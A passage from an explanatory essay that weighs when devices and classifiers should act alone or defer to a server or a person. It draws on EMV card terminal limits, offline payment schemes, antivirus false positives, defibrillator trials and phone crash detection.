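Amazon requires makers of voice-activated Alexa products to support a server check, according to its *Functional Requirements for AVS Products*. The device starts sending audio when it detects the wake word. *Enable Wake Word Verification* explains that if the server determines that the person said "election" or that the sound came from an Amazon commercial, it sends the device an instruction to stop. By then the device has already sent the half second before the supposed wake word and whatever the person said next. Amazon discards audio in which it cannot find the wake word, but the check can prevent only the mistaken response because the device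 has already made the recording.

### When an antivirus program acted alone

On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee released a faulty update to its antivirus program's virus definitions. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the program wrongly flagged svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus and quarantined it. The computers restarted repeatedly and some may have crashed entirely, according to Microsoft (2010). Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* quoted McAfee as acknowledging "moderate to significant performance issues".

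The mistake had some logic to it, since real malware often injects itself into svchost.exe, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted. But the program could disable the file without anyone's approval, and two offices that had installed the same update were exposed to the same error even if they were thousands of miles apart.

Quarantine is supposed to be reversible, and McAfee soon issued a correction that let users restore the file, but it was hard to deliver. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reported that McAfee's tool for managing company networks had apparently spread the faulty update faster, yet could not undo the damage because the false positive had cut affected computers off from the network.

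The program matched files against a virus description rather than using a learned model, so the incident is not evidence about how accurate classifiers are. It does show the danger of giving many machines the same unchecked authority at once. A server with a list of genuine Windows files could probably have prevented the quarantine. But the error came from a central source, and a server that gives wrong verdicts can do as much damage just as quickly. A second stage protects against such errors only if it has information that the first stage lacked.

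### What escalation costs the user

Escalation sends data away from the device. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* that Chrome can now send Google the content of web pages and of the clipboard, to which scammers sometimes trick people into copying harmful commands. A clipboard may just as easily hold a password. Most escalated cases may turn out to be innocent, and those users still lose some privacy.

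The cost rule can include this loss. Suppose designers price the exposure of a private item at $50, which raises the cost of a review from $5 to $55. The escalation threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.055, so the device drops more doubtful cases and sends fewer innocent ones to review. But the score above which the device may act alone falls from 0.9995 to 0.9945, so it may do so more often. This is awkward for supporters of a strict ban on the device acting alone, who have to accept the first change and reject the second even though both follow from the same added cost.

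Some designers avoid the loss of privacy by keeping everything local. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) runs both stages on one machine. Its first check takes an average of 39 milliseconds on the main processor, and its deeper check takes 22 milliseconds on an AI chip. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a scam detector for private chats, developed with the Singapore government, that sends no data to the cloud. However, a local second stage lacks a server's information about other users.

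Escalation also takes time. Defender can hold a suspicious file for 10 seconds while it waits for the servers, and Microsoft allows administrators to add up to 50 more. A minute is a nuisance for someone opening a document, but in other settings it could be decisive. Let *D* be the harm that a real violation does during the wait. Review then costs *c* + *qD* on average, and acting alone is cheaper when

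*q* > (*F* − *c*) / (*F* + *D*)

Suppose a miss now costs $100,000 and $90,000 of this harm occurs before the reviewer can answer. With *F* still at $10,000 and *c* at $5, the device should act alone whenever the probability is above about 0.1. A delay can therefore make escalation the worse choice even when the reviewer never makes a mistake.

Finally, the device needs a connection. Block at first sight does not work if the user has turned off cloud protection or the automatic submission of files, and a laptop without internet access can use only its local engines. If no answer arrives from the cloud before the waiting period ends, Defender lets the file run.

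## The case for letting the device decide within fixed limits: payment terminals

Checking every case with a server takes time and money, and the server is sometimes unreachable. The card industry has long let payment terminals approve small purchases by themselves, while capping the amount, counting the approvals and sending a random sample to the bank anyway. The terminal can sometimes be wrong, provided the banks know in advance how much its mistakes can cost.

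The rules come from EMV, the chip-card standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. An EMV terminal applies fixed rules, unlike the classifiers in browsers and phones, which use learned models. The comparison is still useful because the terminal has the same three options: let a case through, stop it, or pass it to a server with more information. The limits on its authority also don't depend on how it decides, so designers could put similar limits on a neural network.

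### Three checks on every payment

A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gave the customer the card, and the acquirer handles payments for the shop. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) sets out three checks, called terminal risk management, that protect both banks.

**Floor limit.** The terminal marks a payment for online approval if it reaches the floor limit. A shopper might try to avoid a limit of 100 by splitting a purchase of 120 into two payments of 60. To catch this, the terminal may keep a short log and add the card's most recent payment to the current one, which brings the second payment to 120. This check is easy to get around because the terminal adds only the latest entry, so three payments of 40 would pass, and it has no record of what the customer spent in other shops.

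**Random selection.** The terminal also sends some payments below the floor limit online. EMVCo's reason is that regular contact with the issuer protects against "threats that might be undetectable in an offline environment". A card that its owner reported stolen an hour ago would be one example. The payment network, such as Visa, sets a target percentage for small payments and a higher maximum for those just under the floor limit. Above a threshold amount, the chance of selection rises in a straight line:

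chance = target + (maximum − target) × (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold)

Suppose the floor limit is 100, the threshold 40, the target 20 percent and the maximum 70 percent. For a payment of 70, the chance is

20 + (70 − 20) × (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 20 + 50 × 0.5 = 45 percent

The exact figure is 45 in 99, because the terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and selects the payment if the number is 45 or lower. A payment of 30 has a 20 percent chance of being selected, and a payment of 95 has a 66 percent chance. A thief who makes payments of 70 in five different shops has about a 5 percent chance of avoiding the issuer every time. With five payments of 30, the chance rises to 33 percent, but the thief gets 150 instead of 350.

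**Velocity checking.** The card counts its transactions and stores the count at the last online approval. The difference is the number of payments since that approval. The issuer can store two limits for this number on the card. If the lower limit is 3 and the upper limit is 6, the fourth payment should go online, but a terminal without a connection may still approve it and the next two. The seventh exceeds the upper limit, and the issuer can have the terminal refuse it. A successful online payment resets the difference to zero. If the terminal cannot read the counters, it treats both limits as exceeded.

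The card stores the counters, so they work across shops. With a floor limit of 100 and refusal after six offline payments, a thief can take less than 600 from one card before a terminal has to contact the issuer. A counter can also trigger a check on the cardholder instead of a call to the bank. According to *Contactless cards explained*, a guide from the British consumer group Which?, UK banks originally asked for a PIN once contactless spending passed £300 or after five contactless payments in a row.

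### How findings become decisions

The terminal records its findings as a row of yes-or-no entries, the terminal verification results. One entry shows that the payment reached the floor limit, another that the terminal selected it at random, and others that the card has expired or the PIN check failed. The entries do not determine what happens next. The banks decide that through action codes, which are lists of the findings that should lead to a particular outcome:

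- The *denial* code lists findings for which the terminal refuses the payment without contacting the issuer.
- The *online* code lists findings that send the payment to the issuer.
- The *default* code lists findings for which the terminal refuses the payment if it should have gone online but could not.

The issuer can store its three codes on the card and the acquirer can store three more in the terminal. A finding has its effect if either bank has listed it. The banks might choose these settings:

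| Finding | Codes that list it | With a connection | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | None | Approve locally | Approve locally |
| Selected at random | Online | Ask the issuer | Approve locally |
| Lower counter limit exceeded | Online | Ask the issuer | Approve locally |
| Upper counter limit exceeded | Online, default | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
| Floor limit reached | Online, default | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
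| Card not valid for this type of purchase | Denial | Refuse | Refuse |

The default code lets the banks choose fail-open or fail-closed separately for each finding. Banks can also disagree about the same finding. ID TECH's *Terminal action analysis* mentions that some issuers have terminals refuse expired cards immediately, while others prefer to receive the request so they can approve some of these cards.

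If a card has no online or default code, the terminal acts as if the issuer had listed every finding. EMVCo also strongly recommends that acquirers list failed card authentication in the terminal's own online and default codes. Otherwise a criminal could make a card with codes that list no findings, and terminals would approve all its payments offline.

### Why the card can only add caution

The terminal's decision is preliminary. The terminal sends it to the card's chip for confirmation, and the chip can run further checks designed by the issuer. The chip can change an offline approval to an online request or a refusal, but it can approve a payment offline only if the terminal has already decided to do so. Both devices must therefore approve a payment for it to go through offline.

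The chip is useful as a second device because it can keep a running total of what the cardholder has spent offline, while the terminal has information about the shop and the purchase. If the connection fails after the terminal has requested online approval, the terminal sends the chip a second request, and the chip can still decline the payment.

These safeguards restrict approvals much more than refusals. Either device can refuse a payment of any size without contacting a server, even though a refusal can have significant consequences for the customer. Refusals are therefore EMV's clearest departure from the principle. A refusal may be tolerable for a customer with cash or a second card, but much less so for someone who is out of fuel and has no other way to pay.

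### Setting the floor limit

The cost rule for escalation can also give a floor limit. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the money spent is fraudulent, an online check costs *c*, and the check stops all fraud. Skipping the check on a payment of amount *A* then loses *qA* on average, so the check is worthwhile only when

*A* > *c* / *q*

In Britain in 2015, fraud made up just under 0.036 percent of contactless payments by value, according to *Guest Comment* (Bailey, 2017), written when Bailey headed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks. At that rate, if an online check cost one penny, the floor limit would be about £28. An average contactless payment, which was £9.52, would lose about a third of a penny to fraud, so a one-penny check on it would cost more than it saved. However, that fraud rate already reflected the caps and counters, and thieves would have tried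 harder without them.

The formula also shows why floor limits should fall as communication gets cheaper. At a tenth of a penny per check, the limit drops to £2.80, and if a check costs nothing, every payment should go online.

### Fraud below the limit

British banks lowered their floor limits well before chip cards. *Preventing plastic card fraud in the UK* (Webb, 1996) describes a campaign that followed after card fraud doubled between 1988 and 1990. The banks chose mainly to require authorization for more payments, and the share that needed it rose from 10–12 percent before 1992 to 35 percent in 1995. They could have put photographs on cards and told shop staff to compare faces, but that might have exposed staff to intimidation and violence.

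Losses at the point of sale fell by 49 percent between 1991 and 1994. Lower floor limits cannot account for the whole fall, because the banks also introduced a "Hot Card File" that quickly sent shops the details of lost and stolen cards. It let shops catch these cards even when a payment was below the limit.

Contactless cards brought the problem back. Bailey reported in 2017 that retailers were processing 45 percent of contactless payments offline, sometimes because it was cheaper or more convenient and sometimes because they had no choice, as on aircraft. The terminal checked the card against the database of lost and stolen cards only after accepting the payment, so a thief could sometimes use a card its owner had already canceled. Even so, contactless fraud was only about 0.5 percent of all card fraud.

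Visa planned to send almost all British contactless payments online later in 2019. By September, both Visa and Mastercard had reduced their UK contactless floor limits to zero, according to Worldpay's *Final reminder* (2019) to retailers. Every payment is above zero, so each one goes online. The networks could therefore withdraw the terminals' authority to decide by changing one number. They kept exceptions for places where waiting is impractical or connections are poor, including buses, toll roads and parking. ACS, which represents British convenience stores, warned that the change might make contactless payments slower.

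Contactless fraud has since fallen as a share of spending. Which? puts losses in the first half of 2025 at 1.2 pence per £100 spent, compared with the 3.6 pence implied by Bailey's figure for 2015. Online checks may have contributed to the fall, but banks changed much else in those ten years, including their fraud detection and the maximum contactless payment.

### When the limits did not work

In 2014, British contactless cards had a limit of £20 per payment and required a PIN after five payments in a row, so a lost card should have cost at most £100. Emms, Arief and colleagues, in *Harvesting High Value Foreign Currency Transactions from EMV Contactless Credit Cards*, found that payments in a foreign currency bypassed both limits. They noticed while building a mathematical model of the EMV standard that it did not specify what should happen when the card and the terminal used different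 currencies. When they tested real cards, Visa credit cards approved contactless payments of up to €999,999.99 offline and without a PIN, although the same cards stopped at a total of £85 when the payments were in pounds.

The other cards were safe because Visa debit cards declined foreign-currency payments and Mastercard's cards requested online approval whatever the currency. Emms and colleagues did not submit payments to a live banking system, so they did not show that a bank would have paid out. They proposed that Visa's credit cards request online approval or require a PIN for foreign-currency payments. A cap covers only the situations its designers foresaw, and Mastercard's cards avoided the problem because they escalated instead of relying on the cap.

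Japan had a much more expensive failure in iD, a contactless payment service separate from EMV. Criminals stole card details through fake websites, registered them on phones and made repeated small payments offline. Card companies normally deactivate the iD account after such thefts, but this did not stop offline payments. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Aeon Financial Service, the financial arm of a retail group, put its losses at ¥9.9 billion, with tens of thousands of cardholders affected.

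Another report in The Japan Times shows how a gang could work within the limits. Police arrested five people on suspicion of buying about ¥1.64 million worth of heated tobacco products at one convenience store in three days. They allegedly used the card details of 148 people to make 167 purchases, each under ¥10,000 and averaging about ¥9,820. At that average, Aeon's losses would equal about a million payments.

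A counter on each card would hardly have helped here, because the gang made barely more than one purchase per victim. Random selection might have helped, because with the percentages from the example above and a floor limit of ¥10,000, a terminal would have sent more than two-thirds of these purchases online. EMV's caps and counters limit the loss on each card but not the number of cards that criminals can use.

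### Who pays for a wrong approval

In Britain, customers can claim a full and immediate refund if a thief uses their contactless card, according to Bailey. Saga reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says customers get all their money back in more than 98 percent of cases. The bank can refuse the refund if it proves that the customer authorized the payment or was careless with the card's security features.

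The shop's position depends on how it handled the payment. EMV Connection's *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* (2016) describes three choices for American shops that lose their connection:

- If the terminal and the chip approve the payment offline, the usual network rules decide who bears the loss from a counterfeit card. Above the network's floor limit, the shop may have no protection if the customer's account is short of money.
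- The shop can let the customer leave and request approval later. If the issuer then declines, the shop may bear the loss.
- The shop can submit the payment without any approval from the issuer, and may have to bear the loss if someone disputes it.

The floor limit therefore controls the terminal and also determines how far a shop can rely on the terminal's decision without taking on the risk itself. A bank that allows a higher limit gains sales and accepts more losses, so it has a financial reason to choose the limit carefully.

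### Why offline approval is returning

Online approval protects against stolen cards but makes shops dependent on their connections. In April 2025, a power cut in Spain and Portugal left about 55 million people unable to pay digitally, according to *Mastercard va asigura continuitatea plăților în Europa* (Curierul Național, 2026). *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70 percent thought losing their country's biggest payment provider for a day would seriously threaten financial stability. Yet 92 percent said people there could pay offline only in limited or proprietary ways, or not at all.

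Sweden has gone back to offline approval for emergencies. Its central bank, the Riksbank, agreed on a plan with banks, card networks and retailers in October 2025, which it set out in *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025). The aim was to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card during disruptions of up to seven days. The plan relies on the existing EMV chip and combines several limits:

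- The floor limit is at least 2,000 kronor, about €200, and the issuer bears the risk of payments within it.
- The chip has a cumulative limit that covers at least a household's essential purchases for a week. It resets when a payment goes online.
- The customer must insert the physical card and enter the PIN. Contactless payments don't qualify.
- The terminal must always try to reach the bank first.

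The scheme took effect on July 1, 2026, and covers most Visa and Mastercard cards that the participating banks have issued to adults, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). It excludes people whose bank won't grant them an overdraft, because an offline approval can overdraw an account. Most of them are under 18, but adults banks consider poor credit risks may also have no working card in a crisis.

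Other countries are following. RegAlert (2026) reports that Iceland's central bank has allowed people to buy necessities offline with a chip and PIN, up to 50,000 krónur per card. Mastercard will require offline capability on all new European cards from February 2027 and on newly installed terminals by May 2027, according to mobiFlip's *Mastercard macht Kartenzahlungen für Stromausfälle fit* (2026). Each bank will set its own limit, up to €200 per payment.

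These schemes let terminals approve payments for a different reason than the old contactless rules did. British shops often processed payments offline for convenience, even when they could have contacted the bank. A Swedish terminal may approve a purchase on its own only after it has tried and failed to get an answer. This is a weaker exception to the principle, and the PIN removes much of the risk from stolen cards. There is no evidence yet from any scheme of how much fraud a long outage would bring, and Tronco notes that it is still unresolved who should bear the losses from offline payments.

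### What a classifier could borrow

Separating findings from consequences would also work well for on-device classifiers. A classifier could flag a message as similar to a known scam, while a separate table that people can read and change determines whether the phone shows a warning, hides the message or contacts a server. A company could then stop the device from acting on the classifier's findings alone without retraining the model, much as Visa and Mastercard did for terminals with their zero floor limits. The rule that a second device may only add caution would work too, provided that the second device has information of its own.

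Counters help when a model keeps making mistakes about the same person. For example, a phone might hide five messages and then have to stop until a server or the user has confirmed some of them. But counters do little when many devices each make the same mistake once. In the McAfee incident, quarantining a single file was enough to stop each computer from working properly, so a limit of five would not have prevented the failures. Only a server that received reports from many computers could have detected the pattern.

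Random selection has a privacy problem that hardly arises with payments. The issuer eventually learns about every card payment, so sending one early reveals little, but a private photo might never leave the phone unless it was selected. If a phone sent a random one in 10,000 photos for review, a stranger would examine, on average, one innocent picture from a library of 10,000. Random checks are therefore easier to justify for suspicious files or web pages than for family photos.

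The floor limit is the hardest to copy. A terminal has the exact amount of a payment before it decides, and a wrong approval can hardly cost more than that. A classifier's score estimates how likely a violation is, not how much harm a mistake would do. Designers can limit the harm by restricting what the device may do, for example by letting it lock a screen that the owner can unlock. They cannot scale down a police report in this way, because no false accusation is trivial.

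EMV's limits address missed violations, while supporters of the principle worry most about false accusations. When a terminal approves a stolen card, it has missed a violation, as a prefilter does when it drops a guilty case. The principle allows a device to let cases through, and a low floor limit keeps the loss from each miss small. The bank can usually refund a stolen payment in full, and often has to bear the loss itself. When a company's classifier wrongly reports a customer, most of the loss stays with the customer, so the company has much less reason to set its limits carefully.

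## The case for acting at once when there is no time to ask

When a payment has to wait for the bank, the customer loses a few seconds. In some emergencies, a person could die in that time. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart without waiting for anyone's approval, and a car with automatic emergency braking can brake before its driver reacts. People who defend such devices argue that the ban on acting alone must not apply where waiting would do more harm than a mistaken action.

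### The delay test

Let *q* be the probability that the emergency is real, *D* the harm that waiting for an answer would do if it is, and *F* the harm of acting by mistake. The device should act at once when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*F*

or, rearranged, when *q* is above *F* / (*F* + *D*). This is the cost rule for escalation without the price of a review, which hardly matters when a life is at stake. The test assumes that the server or person would answer correctly. If they might not, there is less reason to wait.

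Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) and braking slows it by 8 meters per second every second, so it needs 25 meters to stop. If its camera picks up what may be a stopped truck 25 meters ahead, the car can just avoid it by braking at once. If it waits half a second for a server's answer, it covers 10 meters before braking and hits the truck at about 28 miles per hour. Even a delay of a tenth of a second leads to a collision at about 13 miles per hour.

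Suppose also that the faster collision does $200,000 of harm and that a needless emergency stop does $2,000 on average, because another car occasionally runs into the back. The car should then brake without asking if the probability of a truck is above 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1 percent.

If the truck is 60 meters away, the car can wait up to 1.75 seconds and still stop in time. *D* is then zero for a half-second delay, so the car should ask. Serious danger therefore justifies acting alone only when the device has no time to ask.

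If the threshold is 1 percent, 99 out of 100 stops made right at it would be needless, and drivers might switch the system off. *F* should therefore include the protection that people lose when false alarms make them give up on a device.

American regulators have accepted that cars should brake without asking the driver. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. It also requires a forward collision warning, which can prompt the driver to brake first. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply.

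Carmakers including Honda, Nissan and Volkswagen objected that the high test speeds would cause more mistaken braking, as Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reported. Their objection has some basis in physics. Doubling a car's speed quadruples its stopping distance, so the car must judge objects four times as far away.

The rule does test for false activation. According to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from a maker of test equipment, the car must handle a steel plate in its path and a gap between two other vehicles without braking needlessly. These tests cover two situations that could fool a sensor, but they cannot measure how often a car brakes needlessly over millions of miles of ordinary driving.

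### How an implanted defibrillator decides

Doctors place an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) in people at high risk of sudden cardiac death. The device monitors the heart for two dangerous rhythms that arise in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood. A patient in fibrillation soon loses consciousness and cannot approve a shock.

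*Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) dates the first human implant of an ICD to 1980. The patient, a 57-year-old woman, later went into fibrillation, and the device ended it. In a trial with 2,521 heart failure patients, ICDs reduced deaths over five years by 23 percent compared with a placebo. This is strong evidence that a device acting alone can save lives.

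ICDs mostly follow fixed rules, which doctors adjust for each patient. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, explain the rules in devices made by their employer. The ICD measures each interval between heartbeats and counts it as fast if it corresponds to a rate above a set limit, such as 200 beats a minute. When eight of the last ten intervals are fast, the ICD declares an episode and starts a timer. The timer resets if fewer than six of the last ten are fast at any point. If the rhythm is still fast when the timer runs out, the ICD prepares to treat it.

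Doctors can add checks that distinguish dangerous rhythms from harmless ones:

- **Onset.** Exercise usually raises the heart rate gradually, whereas ventricular tachycardia typically starts abruptly.
- **Stability.** Atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers that an ICD should not shock, makes the ventricles beat irregularly. Ventricular tachycardia is usually regular.
- **Shape.** The ICD compares the electrical signal with a stored recording of the patient's normal heartbeat. The usual setting requires a 94 percent match before the ICD classifies the fast rhythm as harmless.

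The ICD's fail-safe default is to treat. If it has no stored recording, it counts the signal as a mismatch. Doctors can also set another timer that overrides a decision to withhold treatment if the heart keeps racing.

Treatment often starts with antitachycardia pacing, which is milder than a shock: the ICD sends a burst of small electrical pulses to interrupt the rhythm. In one trial, pacing ended about three-quarters of fast ventricular tachycardias, according to De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* Doctors can also set the ICD to recheck the rhythm before delivering a shock.

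### What happened when doctors made the device wait

An inappropriate treatment is one that an ICD gives for a rhythm that did not call for it. A needless shock is painful and can itself set off a dangerous rhythm. The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether ICDs would do better if they were slower to act. It randomly assigned patients to three groups, whose settings Zanker and colleagues list:

| Heart rate per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
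|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The delays start once the ICD has detected an episode. At heart rates below 250 beats per minute, the delayed group's devices also compared the signal's shape with that of a normal heartbeat.

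Both new approaches greatly reduced inappropriate treatment. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, such treatment was 79 percent less frequent with the high-rate settings than with conventional ones, and the death rate was 55 percent lower. In *AHA*, a conference report from Cardiovascular Business, the investigators suggested that patients had suffered less heart damage from needless shocks, but cautioned that few patients had died in the trial.

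Appropriate treatments also became less frequent, without any increase in bad outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) took this as a sign that many slower ventricular tachycardias stop on their own. It also raised the possibility that pacing, which is thought to be the gentle option, does harm, and called the results "hypothesis generating".

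Later evidence supports waiting. De Sensi and colleagues cite a further analysis of MADIT-RIT in which many rhythms ended by themselves during the longer delay, and the ICDs treated those that continued. Patients did not faint or die more often. In another trial, ADVANCE III, some ICDs were set to begin treatment only after 30 of 40 intervals were fast, instead of 18 of 24. At 200 beats a minute, this raises the minimum wait from 5.4 to 9 seconds. Treatments fell by 37 percent, again without more fainting.

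Doctors had overestimated the delay test's *D* for many fast rhythms. Waiting also gave the device better evidence, since a rhythm that lasts 12 seconds is more likely to need treatment than one that has lasted one second. A device that cannot ask anyone can still keep monitoring, and how long it should wait depends on the danger. At 250 beats a minute, even the delayed group's ICDs waited only 2.5 seconds.

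Every ICD in MADIT-RIT acted alone, so the trial is not evidence for sending the decision to a server. Its results also may not apply to patients who have already survived a dangerous rhythm, because it enrolled only people who had an ICD as a precaution. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, paid for the trial.

### When the device waits too long

Stricter rules can make an implantable defibrillator (ICD) miss a life-threatening rhythm. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (2017) describes ten patients whose ICDs were working normally but did not treat fibrillation in time. Five died. Fibrillation that went untreated despite recommended settings accounted for 56 percent of sudden deaths and 11 percent of all deaths during the study period. The general settings had interacted badly with features of particular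 brands, such as rules that made the device too quick to count an episode as over. Doctors had applied limits that worked in one manufacturer's devices to devices that counted heartbeats differently.

Monkhouse and colleagues, in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, report a similar surprise at Barts Heart Centre in London. In 2020 they reviewed 849 patients with cautious settings and found no missed ventricular rhythms. They later identified six patients who had died unexpectedly without receiving appropriate shocks. They found these cases only because the ICDs happened to send data after the patients died.

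These discoveries matter because doctors rarely examine an ICD after its owner dies. Accuracy studies rely mostly on patients who survived, so they tend to leave out the worst mistakes. One such study found that a Medtronic algorithm recognized 98.6 percent of ventricular tachycardias. Another, which could check the rhythm against signals from the heart's upper chambers, found that it recognized 90 percent.

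Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in the *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, worry about the opposite bias. A failure to treat is recorded in detail, but a patient whose ICD correctly withholds treatment never learns of the harm avoided. They therefore give randomized trials more weight than individual cases. This seems right for choosing general settings, because a trial that counts all deaths reflects both the deaths that waiting prevents and those it causes. But trials may be too small to reveal a rare conflict between two settings, and individual cases are most useful for finding those.

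Monkhouse and colleagues want doctors to examine every ICD after death, much as investigators recover an aircraft's black box. They prefer that this happen within 24 to 48 hours, because an ICD has little memory and may overwrite its record of the fatal episode. Their proposal shows that if review afterward is to replace review beforehand, the device has to keep a record and someone has to read it, including for cases in which the device did nothing. A company that studied only its classifier's interventions would miss the cases in which it should have intervened but didn't.

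### Letting the patient cancel

A wearable defibrillator protects people who may need an ICD only for a while, or cannot have one yet. It reads the heartbeat through electrodes on the skin, which makes it more prone to false alarms than an ICD. Before a shock, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders, and the patient can prevent the shock by pressing a button. Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024) studied 134 patients in Berlin for *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*. The patients' devices allowed 25 seconds before a shock for suspected fibrillation and, for most patients, 60 seconds for tachycardia.

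The devices gave 3,019 false alarms, which affected 78 of the patients. Patients ended 61 percent of these alarms with the button, and the rest stopped automatically. Nobody received an inappropriate shock.

The button works well because a conscious patient does not need an immediate shock. Someone in fibrillation cannot press it, so an unpressed button is strong evidence of an emergency. Suppose that only one alarm in 100 is real and that one conscious patient in 1,000 fails to press the button. Out of 100 alarms, the button then goes unpressed in the real one and, on average, in about 0.1 of the 99 false ones. The probability that a patient who hasn't pressed it needs a shock is therefore about 91 percent.

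Patients sometimes cancel shocks for dangerous rhythms too. In *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, Veltmann, Winter and colleagues (2020) reported that 22 of the 781 patients in a German registry held back shocks in 47 episodes, 24 of which were sustained ventricular tachycardias. They concluded that the patients had tolerated these rhythms, which had then ended by themselves. The wearable device cannot try pacing first, so without the button it would have shocked people who were awake.

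False alarms can still do harm. One patient in Dang and colleagues' study stopped wearing the device because of frequent false alarms and then died of sudden cardiac death. False alarms did not reduce patients' average wear time, but *F* should include harms like this death.

Semi-automatic external defibrillators, which bystanders can use, give a person a more active role. The device analyzes the rhythm and advises a shock, but the rescuer has to press a button to deliver it, though the rescuer contributes little to the medical judgment. In a small Danish pilot (Betzer and Lyngby 2016, in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress*), 14 ambulance workers and a defibrillator each assessed 20 heart rhythms. The workers were right 93 percent of the time and averaged 6.4 seconds. The defibrillator made no mistakes and took 6.7 seconds.

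The rescuer is better than the defibrillator at checking that nobody is touching the patient. Having to press the button also seems to be a small obstacle. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* tested semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators with 236 untrained people, and 226 of them delivered a shock without any instruction. An urgent decision can therefore still be left to a person who is already there and has only one thing to check.

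### Emergency calls from ski slopes

iPhones and Apple Watches can detect a severe car crash and call the emergency services, giving the user's location, as West (2026), in *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car*, describes. This can help someone whom nobody else would find. In June 2026, firefighters in Oregon rescued a driver trapped on a steep embankment after a watch alerted 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026).

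Apple released its crash detection feature in September 2022, and ordinary falls and amusement rides soon triggered it. An Ohio dispatch center received 12 calls in three weeks from the phones of roller coaster riders, according to University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022). Ski areas produced far more. Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash alerts in one December weekend, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 14 Car Crash Detection* (2022). In one week of January, its dispatchers received 185 false calls from Apple devices, twice the number of calls they normally get in a week, Entrepreneur reported. A Minnesota sheriff counted 155 false calls that winter, starting from December 1, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

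Apple's countdown failed to prevent these calls because skiers had their phones inside thick clothing and did not notice it. Fox 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* describes a 10-second delay followed by a 10-second countdown with loud warning sounds. If only one alert in 100 is real and half of the unharmed skiers miss the countdown, a skier who does not respond has only about a 2 percent chance of needing help. The same kind of countdown works for a defibrillator patient, but it is almost useless here because silence does not reliably mean that the person is unconscious.

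Crash detection technically obeys the principle, since the phone escalates the case and a dispatcher decides whether to send help. Livermore Fire's *Apple's Crash Detection* explains that some centers call the phone back first. But neither Apple nor the skier pays for the dispatcher's time. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reported that Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's 911 center, said it was "diverting essential resources away from people who need it". Any assessment of human review should therefore count the delay to other callers, especially when only one dispatcher is on duty.

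Apple adjusted the feature in November 2022 and sent four employees to observe the Summit County center. Apple said the feature had already helped save several lives, but it was unclear whether the changes had reduced false calls from skiers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to False Crash Detection Report* (2023). All these counts come from the feature's first fall and winter, so they are weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes now. They do show the weakness of relying on corrections after release, since dispatchers discovered the skiing problem while answering real emergencies. ICD settings, by contrast, went through randomized trials.

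### Which uses can wait

Many uses that seem urgent fail the delay test. A message can wait a few seconds for a server to check it with hardly any harm to the recipient, so *D* is close to zero. If the message is end-to-end encrypted, sending its content to a server may be unacceptable, but that objection is about privacy rather than delay. The phone could show a warning immediately and let the recipient decide, as WhatsApp's Scam Alert does.

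Police reports can wait for human review too. A child may be in immediate danger, so reviewers should be available at all hours, but the case for skipping them is weak because a check that takes minutes adds little to the time the police will need to identify and find someone. Closing an account is rarely urgent either. If the account is sending thousands of scam messages, the company can limit how many it sends while someone examines the case.

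Other cases are urgent but allow a reversible first step. A thief with an unlocked phone can do damage within seconds, so Android's Theft Detection Lock is right to lock the screen without asking. A program that has begun to encrypt a user's files may destroy them before a server answers, but the computer can pause the program and then ask whether to delete it.

A lost connection does not make a decision urgent, although designers must still decide what the device should do until the connection returns. The strongest exceptions are devices like implantable defibrillators (ICDs), which perform a narrow task for a patient whose doctor has judged the risk worthwhile. A classifier that scans everyone's messages has a broad task, and no one has judged the risk for each person affected. A company that wants it to act alone would have to show what harm a delay of a few seconds would do.

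## The case for keeping every verdict on the device, or for not scanning

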